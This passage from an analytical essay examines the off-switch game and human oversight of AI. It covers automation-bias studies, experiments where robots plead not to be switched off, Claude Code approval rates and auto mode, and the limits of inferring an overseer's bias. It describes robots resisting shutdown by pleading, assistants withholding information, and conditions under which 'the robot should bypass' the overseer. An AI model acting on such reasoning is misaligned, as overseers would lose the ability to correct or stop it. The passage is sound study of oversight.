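| Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced | 81.3% (correct suggestion) | 24.8% | 0.57 |
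| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 82.3% (correct suggestion) | 45.5% | 0.37 |
| Aneurysm study, inexperienced | 63.3% (no AI) | 23.3% | 0.63 |
| Aneurysm study, moderately experienced | 60.0% (no AI) | 46.7% | 0.22 |
| Aneurysm study, very experienced | 63.3% (no AI) | 63.3% | 0 |
| Eye-tracking study | 71% (no AI) | 39% | 0.45 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early-stage | 77.3% (correct estimate) | 45.3% | 0.32 |
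| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, advanced | 90.7% (correct estimate) | 89.3% | 0.01 |

Experience helps in every study that measured it, but Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced group still went along more than a third of the time. In the +10/−20 example, a robot should still ask a person with perfect judgement if the estimate is below 0.75, as all nine are. For someone who errs 30% of the time, the limit drops to 0.47, which three of the estimates exceed. The way the machine presents its advice can also change the tendency. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, cues about the advice's reliability raised scores by 7.6 points.

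### When the robot objects

A robot can also influence the overseer by appealing to her feelings. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to and said it was scared.

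Of the 43 people who heard the robot object to being switched off, 13 left it on, compared with only 1 of the 42 who heard no objection. Among those who switched it off, people who had heard the objection waited 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 for the others. The robot's earlier jokes and chat about itself did not significantly affect whether people left it on.

The participants who left the robot on mostly acted out of sympathy. Eight of the 14 felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will, while others mentioned curiosity or a fear of doing something wrong. None of these reasons requires believing that the robot was right, so this isn't automation bias in the usual sense, but it also makes people less likely to switch the robot off. If the robot's objection makes people comply with probability t, and they otherwise behave like the second group, t is about 0.29.

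In this experiment, the experimenter had offered participants a free choice and nothing bad would happen either way, so leaving the robot on was not really an error. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, instead told 106 students at the start to switch the robot off when the task was over. When the students went to do so, the robot said it was afraid of the dark and asked them not to. A third of the students (35) left it on.

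This is close to the 30% in the first experiment, despite the explicit instruction. But this study was a follow-up rather than an exact replication, and every participant heard the plea, so it had no comparison with a silent robot. People who had supervised the robot during the task were about as likely to give in as those who had worked with it as equals. Those with more positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to leave it on.

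An earlier experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found a weaker effect when the robot made no plea. Őrsi and colleagues report that all the participants switched the robot off, which would supposedly erase its memory and personality, but they hesitated almost three times as long if it had been intelligent and agreeable.

In the off-switch game, a robot that pleads still counts as deferring, because the switch works. But pleading raises t, which brings the result of deferring closer to that of bypassing the overseer. This benefits her only if bypassing her would have been better anyway. An ideal robot therefore has a reason to talk her out of pressing the switch exactly when it has a reason to bypass her, so a designer who worries about bypassing should also worry about pleading.

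### Approving a coding agent's actions

The largest body of data on people approving an AI system's actions comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In its manual mode, the agent asks the user before it runs most commands or edits files. This resembles an off-switch game with many rounds, except that an action goes ahead only if the user approves it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models this repeated choice between acting and asking, and includes the original off-switch game as a special case.

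Claude Code users rarely refuse the agent's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March, reported that users accepted 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, put the figure at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of requests to carry out a particular action. At some point, 62% of users had either turned the prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

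Anthropic concluded that many users approve actions by reflex, and changed the default. Since 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", where a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews actions. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

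Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells Claude Code and benefits if customers stop reviewing each step. The August announcement advertises that auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption and that business users of the mode submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic also designed the studies and chose which results to publish. The figures may still be correct, but independent evidence would be more convincing.

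Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, even though they also more often let it run without any manual approval, according to another Anthropic analysis reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

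This seems plausible, and it would mean that fewer checks beforehand don't always indicate blind trust. However, an interruption isn't necessarily a stop command in the sense of the off-switch game. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In 7% of cases, people interrupted because they already had enough help.

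### What a 97% approval rate can mean

A high approval rate could mean that users don't look, or that nearly everything the agent proposes is fine. Suppose a share p of the proposals are sound, and the user would judge perfectly if she looked. She approves all the sound ones and a share t of the rest:

approval rate = p + (1 − p)t

Very different combinations of p and t give 97%:

| Share of proposals that are sound (p) | Chance of going along (t) |
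|---|---|
| 97% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.85 |
| 70% | 0.90 |

The first row describes a perfect overseer, and the last describes one who hardly checks anything. The gap between plans and individual actions is also hard to interpret, because users may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more that users want to change.

A third possibility is that users read the prompt but can't tell whether to approve the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and people's files. In 80 of them, users had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not give users enough information to decide. For instance, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script without showing what the script does.

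Telling these explanations apart requires knowing which proposals are bad. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. If the others would have recognised the danger had they looked, then about 86% approved without looking, so t was about 0.86. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

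This is much better evidence of over-trust than the approval rate, but the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and they don't seem to represent ordinary users very well. If real users also caught only 13.6% of the proposals that deserved refusal, a refusal rate of 3% would mean that about 22% of all prompts should have been refused. That is hard to believe of an agent's routine commands. Real users are probably more careful with their own work, or refuse many harmless commands because they want something else done.

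*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) offers some independent support. In one condition, participants wrote their own rules for what an agent could do without asking. The agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. This shows that people do approve such actions when asked, but 133 out of 148 isn't an approval rate, because the 148 exclude the actions participants refused.

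The experiment with the testers also measures fatigue. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the model, this raises t from 0.83 to 0.95 and cuts the gain from asking by more than two-thirds. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, similarly warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Each question a robot asks can therefore make later answers less useful.

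Over-trust can also justify bypassing the overseer when answering the robot takes her time and attention. If an action has a 0.7 chance of +10, asking a perfect overseer gains 6 over acting alone, but asking an overseer with t = 0.86 gains only about 0.8. If the time and attention she spends answering are worth more than that, the robot should stop asking her about this kind of action. This is roughly the argument for auto mode, although auto mode replaces the user's check with another one.

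How well that replacement performs depends on the test. In March, Anthropic reported that its automatic reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and advised against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems. The August results also suggest that human review adds little as a backup. The automatic reviewer missed 116 of the planted commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked. The testers had not seen its verdicts, so the same commands were probably hard for both to recognise.

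### Distrust after a failure

People can also trust machines too little. Human-factors researchers call this disuse, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause it. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) calls it automation distrust bias and attributes it to general scepticism about AI or to exaggerated faith in common sense and human expertise.

Seeing a machine fail can make people trust it less. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

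*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), suggests that doctors can make too little use of good advice. Fifty physicians diagnosed difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. According to Sánchez's account, those with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why access helped so little. The physicians may have distrusted the model, or they may have asked it poor questions.

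The model of going along has a mirror image for distrust. Suppose the overseer presses with probability d whatever the proposal is, and otherwise judges for herself. A press is worth 0, so

value of deferring = (1 − d) × V.

If V is positive, distrust can make bypassing the overseer better than deferring to her, but it never makes switching off better than deferring. If she is otherwise perfect, all her errors are false stops. With a 0.7 chance of +10, the earlier limit of six in every seven good actions therefore applies, and the robot should bypass her once d is above about 0.86. Her silence is now strong evidence that the action is good, because she approves only what she has judged for herself. Her press is weak evidence that the action is bad, since at that limit it lowers the chance that the action is good only from 70% to 67%.

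Too little trust is more worrying for safety than too much, because it can give the robot a reason to ignore the overseer rather than switch itself off. The robot could decide to ignore her just after making a serious mistake, when people are most likely to lose trust in it and most need the switch to work.

But the mistake is also evidence about the robot's own judgement. If the mistake shows that the chance of +10 is 0.6, acting without asking is worth −2, so the robot has no reason to bypass her, however distrustful she is. A robot that has just failed should therefore lower its confidence in its own proposals before dismissing her press as an overreaction.

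## Why a bias cannot be read off from behaviour alone

In the examples so far, the robot has known how its overseer errs, for instance that she is 2 units too strict or that she goes along with 60% of its proposals. A real robot would have to learn this, and the obvious evidence is the record of what she has stopped and let through. From that record alone, the robot cannot tell a biased overseer from an unbiased one who wants something else.

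### Wrong scale and wrong sign

An overseer with threshold shift b and noise level s allows an action worth U with probability Φ((U − b)/s). Suppose the robot has proposed the same action so many times that it knows this probability exactly. It can then work out the number inside the brackets, here called z:

z = (U − b)/s, and therefore U = b + s × z.

Her answers reveal z and nothing more. If she allows the action 31% of the time, z is −0.5, and the robot's conclusion about U depends on the b and s it assumes:

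| Assumed threshold shift | U if s = 2 | U if s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| b = −3 (lenient) | −4 | −5 |
| b = 0 (unbiased) | −1 | −2 |
| b = 3 (strict) | +2 | +1 |

If the overseer is unbiased, a robot that assumes the wrong noise level s will misjudge how much she dislikes an action, but it will still conclude that she dislikes it. Assuming the wrong bias b can change that conclusion to "she wants this". For example, a robot that assumes b = 0 when b is actually 3 gets the sign wrong for every action worth between 0 and 3.

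More data helps with noise. For an unbiased overseer with s = 2, the robot can estimate U to within about 0.5 from a hundred answers about one action, and to within about 0.05 from ten thousand. The robot can also learn s itself by comparing actions whose values differ by a known amount. Suppose it offers Alice the same hotel with a voucher worth 2 units, and she allows the booking 69% of the time instead of 31%. The extra 2 units have raised her z by 1, so s is 2.

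No such comparison reveals b, because adding 3 to both the value of every action and her threshold leaves all her answers unchanged.

To find b, the robot needs to know the value of some action independently of her answers. It could propose an action that has no effect. If she stopped it 84% of the time, her threshold shift would be as large as her noise level. This works only if b is the same for every action, which is not true of most of the biases described above. A short-sighted overseer's shift is proportional to the delayed part of an action's value, so an action with no effect would make her look unbiased.

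The robot could also use its belief about its own proposals to estimate the overseer's bias. Suppose an overseer with s = 2 stops 64% of them. If the robot expects its proposals to be worth +1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, it will conclude that she is too strict by 2 units. If it expected them to be worth −1 on average, it would conclude from the same record that she is unbiased. Any error in the robot's belief about its proposals therefore carries over to its estimate of her bias, even though she was supposed to check those proposals.

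The same limit applies to Horter and colleagues' method, which gives suspect answers less weight. The robot reverses its conclusion only if other, less biased answers outweigh a misleading press of the off switch.

Economists who infer preferences from choices face a similar problem. Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that many different reward functions can account for the same behaviour. If an overseer can press or stay silent in each of ten situations, her behaviour consists of ten press rates, but there are twenty values behind it, one for each answer in each situation, as well as her discount factor and her beliefs.

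### Any set of values fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this result. They divide a person into two parts. Her reward function assigns a value to each action in each situation. Her planner turns that reward function into a policy, meaning a complete list of what she would do in every situation, and it contains all her rationality and all her biases. A planner and a reward function fit her if

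planner(reward) = policy.

They then assume that the robot knows the human's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up. The robot can predict her perfectly, so it learns nothing from further observation.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. So the robot cannot rule out any set of values, however strange, by watching the human.

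Three of the pairs that always fit are extreme cases. Suppose Alice refuses every expensive hotel and allows every cheap one. The table adds a fourth explanation, which most people would find more natural:

| Her planner | Her reward function | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 for each answer she gives, 0 for any other | Doing as she says |
| Perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst option | −1 for each answer she gives, 0 for any other | Doing the opposite |
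| Indifferent, following a fixed rule whatever she wants | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Too strict about spending | Positive for some of the expensive hotels | Booking some hotels that she refuses |

The overseer formula also has an anti-rational solution. Changing the signs of U, b and s together leaves (U − b)/s the same. A negative s describes someone who becomes less likely to allow an action as it gets better, so the same record fits an overseer who has the opposite preferences and tends to act against them.

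Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot decides to do, some reward function makes its decision at least half as bad as the worst mistake possible. The robot cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the human's behaviour.

Wängberg and colleagues deliberately use this freedom in their Proposition 4, where they replace an overseer who chooses correctly with probability p by a perfectly rational one whose utility function is u with probability p and −u otherwise. For example, an overseer who chooses wrongly 30% of the time behaves the same as one who always acts on their preferences but has the opposite preferences 30% of the time.

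This is harmless in their analysis because the robot still tries to maximise u. It would matter if the robot took the new description as what she really wants. In the earlier example of an action worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, deferring to an overseer who is wrong 30% of the time is worth 3.1. If her "errors" were real changes of preference, the same answers would be worth 6.7, because each missed stop would count as a gain of 20 instead of a loss of 20.

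A bias can be redescribed as a preference. An overseer who is too strict by 3 units behaves exactly like an unbiased one for whom each action is worth 3 units less, perhaps because she dislikes having machines act for her. We therefore cannot tell from her answers alone whether the 3 units are a mistake or a preference.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This preference is known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has four steps:

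1. Take the shortest pair of planner and reward function that fits. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so a program for the policy needs to be only slightly longer than the program for that pair.
2. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three extreme pairs. For the rational one, the reward function is "1 for whatever the policy does, 0 otherwise", and the planner is "choose the action with the highest reward".
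3. The extreme pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest pair that fits.
4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function gives another pair that fits. The true pair and its exact opposite are therefore about equally short.

How many instructions count as "a few" depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is written as the single symbol 0, so the proof assumes a language in which these simple operations have short programs. Measuring running time as well as length does not avoid the problem, because the extreme pairs can also run almost as fast as the policy.

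These steps show that the extreme pairs are close to the simplest, but they don't show that the true pair is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue separately that it is, and call this a conjecture. A reasonable account of a person has to specify how large each of their biases is in each situation. For example, experimenters found that reminding people of the last digits of their social security number changed what they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear the arguments. An account of someone's biases therefore seems to contain a lot of information that is not in their behaviour.

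Critics have replied that this does not follow. If a person's behaviour comes from a planner working on a reward function, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain exactly those two parts. The extreme pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one, since they are built from the policy. Even a slight difference could matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit of length. If the two minus signs took 10 bits, the true pair would be about 1,000 times as probable as its opposite.

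This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it gives a robot little to rely on. Another reasonable language might make the opposite pair shorter. A brain also seems unlikely to keep its goals and errors in two separate parts that a search for short programs would find.

A second reply is that the same argument would also count against Occam's razor in physics, where few people think it fails. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and a degenerate theory could have no laws and put everything into the initial conditions. But physicists mainly want correct predictions, including predictions of experiments that nobody has done yet, and in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem the robot already has all of those. The competing pairs predict the same press in every possible experiment and differ only in whether it was a mistake.

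A third reply is that people can tell the robot what they want. Someone might say that if she were more rational, she would be exercising instead of watching television. This is valuable evidence in practice, but speaking is also behaviour, and an anti-rational person would say the opposite of what she wanted. To use the evidence, the robot has to assume that what she says is usually true.

Observing how a person reaches a decision might reveal more about what they want than observing the decision alone. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet with an excellent hand, although her opponent has been playing very confidently. She may want his money and be judging by the odds of the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. She would call in either case, but her calculations would differ. Someone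 who could observe them might learn which she wants, provided they knew what each part represented.

### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot needs "normative assumptions" about what a person is likely to value or what counts as approximately rational. Nobody could derive these assumptions from observing the person. People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions.

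A weak assumption rules out some of the extreme explanations. If the robot assumes that its overseer is more likely to allow better actions, s must be positive, which excludes the anti-rational overseer. The assumption does not constrain b, so the robot still cannot distinguish an overseer who is too strict from one who values the actions less.

Finding b requires a more specific assumption, and the earlier examples relied on several. The short-sighted overseer made errors only if 0.95 was the right discount factor for her, and the loss-averse overseer only if a loss of 100 was exactly as bad for her as a gain of 100 was good. These assumptions are sensible, but no record of an overseer's presses could show that they are right for her.

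### When the overseer lacks a fact

A press that looks like a mistake may come from a bias or an unusual preference, but the overseer may also be missing some information. Garber and colleagues study this last possibility with a perfectly rational overseer, in a variant of the earlier file-deletion example.

Her computer now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant has written code of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely. Only the assistant can see the type of code, and running the code has these values:

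| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose she knows the full version number and the assistant always asks. On version 1.0 the code is worth −2 on average, so she presses. On versions 1.1 and 2.0 it is worth +0.5 and +3, so she stays silent. This plan is worth 7/6 overall.

When the assistant has code A, her answers on the two older versions are both wrong. She stops the code on version 1.0, where it is worth +1, and allows it on version 1.1, where it is worth −2. She makes these mistakes because she cannot see which code she is judging, but someone who knew all the facts and watched only these cases might conclude that she was irrational or wanted her computer to malfunction.

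The assistant does better if it runs code A without asking and asks only about code B, a plan worth 4/3. But if the overseer could see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan would be to ask about both types of code, which is worth 1. Giving a rational overseer more information can therefore make the ideal assistant defer to her less often.

Missing information is easier to test for than bias, because the assistant can give the overseer the missing fact. If it tells her that the code is type A, a rational overseer will allow the code on version 1.0 and stop it on version 1.1. If she still stops it on version 1.0, either she doesn't believe the assistant or the cause is something other than missing information. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, always deferring to her is an optimal plan. In this example, that plan is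 worth 5/3 with full information.

Partial communication does not have this guarantee. Letting the assistant send more messages, but still too few to convey everything, can make it defer to the overseer less often in the best plan. The assistant can also benefit from withholding information from her. If she does not consider what its choice to ask her implies, giving her better information sometimes lowers the value of their best plan.

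### Why better predictions do not help

The usual way to improve a model, making it predict better, does not work for modelling human mistakes, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explained in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Like Armstrong and Mindermann after him, he imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, he argues, nobody knows how to extract a reasonable approximation to what that person wants.

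A perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate her perfectly. To do better than she does, the machine must leave out her errors, which requires a model of them. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Predictive accuracy does not show which of her decisions are errors, because the model has to predict both the good and the bad ones.

A robot that could predict every press of the off switch would still need a theory of the overseer's mistakes to know when overruling her would be better for her. Without that theory, it could only do what she would have told it to do.

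Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving, where people behave nearly rationally. The largest practical success supports him. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Designing a city or running a company is much less like driving, and so are many of the decisions for which people would most want an off switch.

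### Learning about known biases

Researchers have made progress by assuming in advance which biases a person might have. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. It models many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how noisy their choices are and how strongly they discount the future. Some don't discount at all, some discount without foreseeing their future impatience ("naive"), and some discount and do foresee it ("sophisticated"). The program calculates how likely each of them would be to act as observed, and uses this to update the probability that each one matches the real person.

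In one test, a simulated person goes out to eat three times. He goes to a doughnut shop twice and once takes a detour to a vegetarian café. A program that allows only for noise infers that he prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought he preferred the café.

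The example shows that a model of bias can reverse a conclusion about what someone wants, but the evidence for the reversal is weak. A probability of 0.59 is only a little better than even, and it depends on the program's prior probability of noisy behaviour. The people's answers had a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so they may have been evenly split. Agreement with other people's guesses is also a weak test, since those guesses could contain the same mistakes as the program's.

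The explanations are easy to confuse in another version, where a person walks the long way to the café and passes a closed noodle shop. He may be avoiding the doughnuts, or he may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. People who had no other information about him favoured false beliefs or ordinary preferences over a struggle with temptation. A separate group, who had already seen him choose the café twice and knew that he had accurate information, favoured temptation.

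*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach with language models as the decision-makers. Its model of imperfect choice includes lapses, a tendency to repeat earlier actions and a mixture of long-term and one-step planning. The paper estimates these together with the preferences, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. It averages over all plausible explanations instead of picking the best one.

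Suppose a robot believes that U is about 1 and that its overseer's threshold is about 0, each with a standard deviation of 2. She has s = 2 and allows the action 31% of the time. However many answers the robot collects, it will end up thinking that U is about 0, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so it cannot tell whether she wants the action. A robot that assumed she was unbiased would become certain that U was −1, but it would have no grounds for that certainty.

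### Learning a bias nobody has named

A robot that could learn any bias from data would not need a list of candidates. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this by training a neural network to act as the planner. Their simulated people moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each type was simulated with and without random noise.

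Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the method could not work without assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in all similar situations. They also assumed either that the person was close to optimal, so that the network could start as a good planner and adjust from there, or that the robot already knew what the person wanted in some tasks. In the second case, the robot knew the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks it observed.

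They scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the reward function that the method had inferred:

| Method | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, starting from near-optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner, knowing the rewards in some tasks | 89.5% |
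| Learn the planner with neither assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the bias improved results by about 7 to 10 percentage points over the standard noise model, but it was almost useless without either of the extra assumptions.

That failure was not due to poor predictions. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted the person's moves when the walls of the grid changed but the rewards stayed the same. For the person who planned perfectly, the results were:

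| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Share of the available reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learn the planner, starting from near-optimal | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learn the planner, knowing the rewards in some tasks | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planning algorithm instead of a network | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that best predicted the person's behaviour had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted, while the least accurate predictor came closest to identifying it. The exact algorithm's accuracy was low partly because many squares had several equally good moves. Even so, the results illustrate Christiano's point quantitatively.

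The last row also shows a practical drawback of using a neural network to learn the bias. The network only approximates planning, and Shah and colleagues judged that the resulting loss in accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The exact algorithm, which assumed near-optimal behaviour, beat the learned planners for every noise-free person, including all the biased ones. For people who were optimal except for noise in their choices, however, its score fell to 8.7%, while the learned planners scored about 91%.

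Misjudging a bias did little damage in these grids, probably because even a biased person often reached the best square and stayed there. The same mistake matters more with an off switch, because an overseer who is too strict never lets the robot reach the outcome that would show what she wanted. The people in the study were also all simulated, and it is a strong assumption that a real person plans the same way across tasks. A loss-averse overseer's bias, for instance, changes direction once she is used to the robot running.

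### Testing for a bias

The newest result is in *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026), which models a user who repeatedly chooses between several options, sees whether each choice succeeds, and gradually comes to favour the options that seem best. An observer that sees only the choices has to work out whether the user perceives the results correctly.

An observer who sees only a user's choices cannot tell whether she has a fixed bias. Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. She perceives success rates of 90% and 70%. An unbiased user whose options really succeeded at those rates would make the same choices with the same probabilities, however long the observer watched. In simulations of up to 800 choices, every classifier that Biechy and colleagues tried was right about 50% of the time, no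 better than chance.

By the same reasoning, an overseer who overlooks half of her robot's failures would behave just like an attentive one with a more reliable robot. An observer that also sees the real results can tell the two overseers apart. A robot often knows what its actions did, which gives it an advantage over the observer in the proof, but it may still not know how much each result matters to its overseer.

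An observer can detect some biases only by intervening. Biechy and colleagues consider a user with confirmation bias, who discounts bad results from an option she already believes in. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user soon gives it up, while the biased user keeps choosing it. In simulation, 16 rounds of forced failures were enough to classify users correctly about 95% of the time. A gentler version, which let users choose freely, took 27 rounds and imposed about 40% fewer failures on unbiased users.

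Forcing failures does not expose every bias. If a user overlooks a fixed fraction of successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, forced failures reveal nothing about her bias. Researchers do not yet know which interventions would expose other fixed biases, or whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

An overseer could reasonably object to such a test, because a robot that failed on purpose to see whether she would press the switch would be causing the harm that the switch is meant to prevent. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real use and that fabricating results should be strictly prohibited. They recommend low-stakes tests that people have consented to.

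## What it costs to mistake a biased overseer for a noisy one

Take an overseer with a threshold shift of b = 2 and no noise. A robot proposes three actions whose values it already knows. She stops the ones worth −1 and +1 and allows the one worth +3. The robot assumes that she is unbiased, so it can only explain the stop at +1 as a random slip. It looks for the noise level s that makes her three answers most likely, which means maximising

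Φ(1/s) × Φ(−1/s) × Φ(3/s).

The three factors are the chances of a press at −1, a press at +1 and silence at +3. The product is largest when s is about 2.3, and the robot's predictions are then poor:

| Value of the action | What she does | Robot's predicted chance that she allows it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Always presses | 33% |
| +1 | Always presses | 67% |
| +3 | Always allows it | 91% |

More data of the same kind would not help. If she gave each answer a hundred times, the best-fitting s would still be 2.3, and the robot would only become surer of it. The robot knows the three values, so it could have worked out that her threshold lies between +1 and +3, but its model fixes the threshold at 0.

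A lenient overseer with b = −2 might stop an action worth −3 and allow ones worth −1 and +1. The robot would fit the same s of 2.3 to her answers, so it would have one model for two people who err in opposite directions. For a robot whose belief about a new action has mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 2, an answer should change the expected value of U as follows:

| Overseer | Expected U after a press | Expected U after silence |
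|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −1.3 | +2.0 |
| Noisy, as the robot believes (b = 0, s = 2.3) | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| Strict (b = 2, no noise) | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Lenient (b = −2, no noise) | −2.9 | +1.3 |

A model that contains only noise cannot represent a biased overseer, because noise weakens both of her answers as evidence, while bias weakens one and strengthens the other.

The mistake changes what the robot does once it is fairly confident. With σ still at 2, the robot, following its mistaken model, bypasses either overseer when μ is above 1.5. It should bypass the strict one when μ is above about 1.04, and it should never bypass the lenient one, because all her presses are correct. At μ = 2 it bypasses her anyway. The average loss is only 0.06 per proposal, but all of it comes from the 2% of cases in which she would have pressed, where the action does 2.7 units of harm on average.

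### Biases as changes to one equation

The main experiments on this kind of mistake date from 2021 and 2022 and concern reward inference, where a robot infers what a person wants from her actions. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the robot's answer against it.

Their simulated people plan with the Bellman update, a standard equation for working out how good a situation is:

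V(x) = the maximum over actions a of the average of [r + γV(x′)]

Here x is the current situation, r is the immediate reward, x′ is the situation that follows, and the average is over everything that might follow. A perfect planner starts with rough values for every situation and applies the update repeatedly until they stop changing. Chan and colleagues produced each bias by altering one part of the equation:

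| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Better actions are only more likely | Boltzmann noise |
| The probabilities of what follows | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are | Illusion of control |
| The probabilities of what follows | Good outcomes seem more likely, or less likely, than they are | Optimism or pessimism |
| The reward r | Losses and gains have different weights | Loss aversion |
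| The sum of present and future | Only the most intense moment counts | "Extremal" bias |
| The discount factor γ | Later consequences shrink or disappear | Myopia |

The first tests used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The robot watched up to 30 steps and updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Its score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. Chan and colleagues then repeated the tests on a small grid of slippery ice and in a driving simulator.

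### Worse than not learning at all

When the robot treated a biased person as merely noisy, its inferences were much worse than when it used the correct model. They could even be worse than its prior, in which case it would have done better to ignore her behaviour. Using the wrong model harmed its inferences far more than any of the biases did when the robot modelled them correctly.

In one example from the ice grid, a person who plans at most four steps ahead cannot see the larger, more distant reward, so she walks to the nearer one. A robot that treats her as noisy concludes that the nearer reward is almost as good as the distant one, or better.

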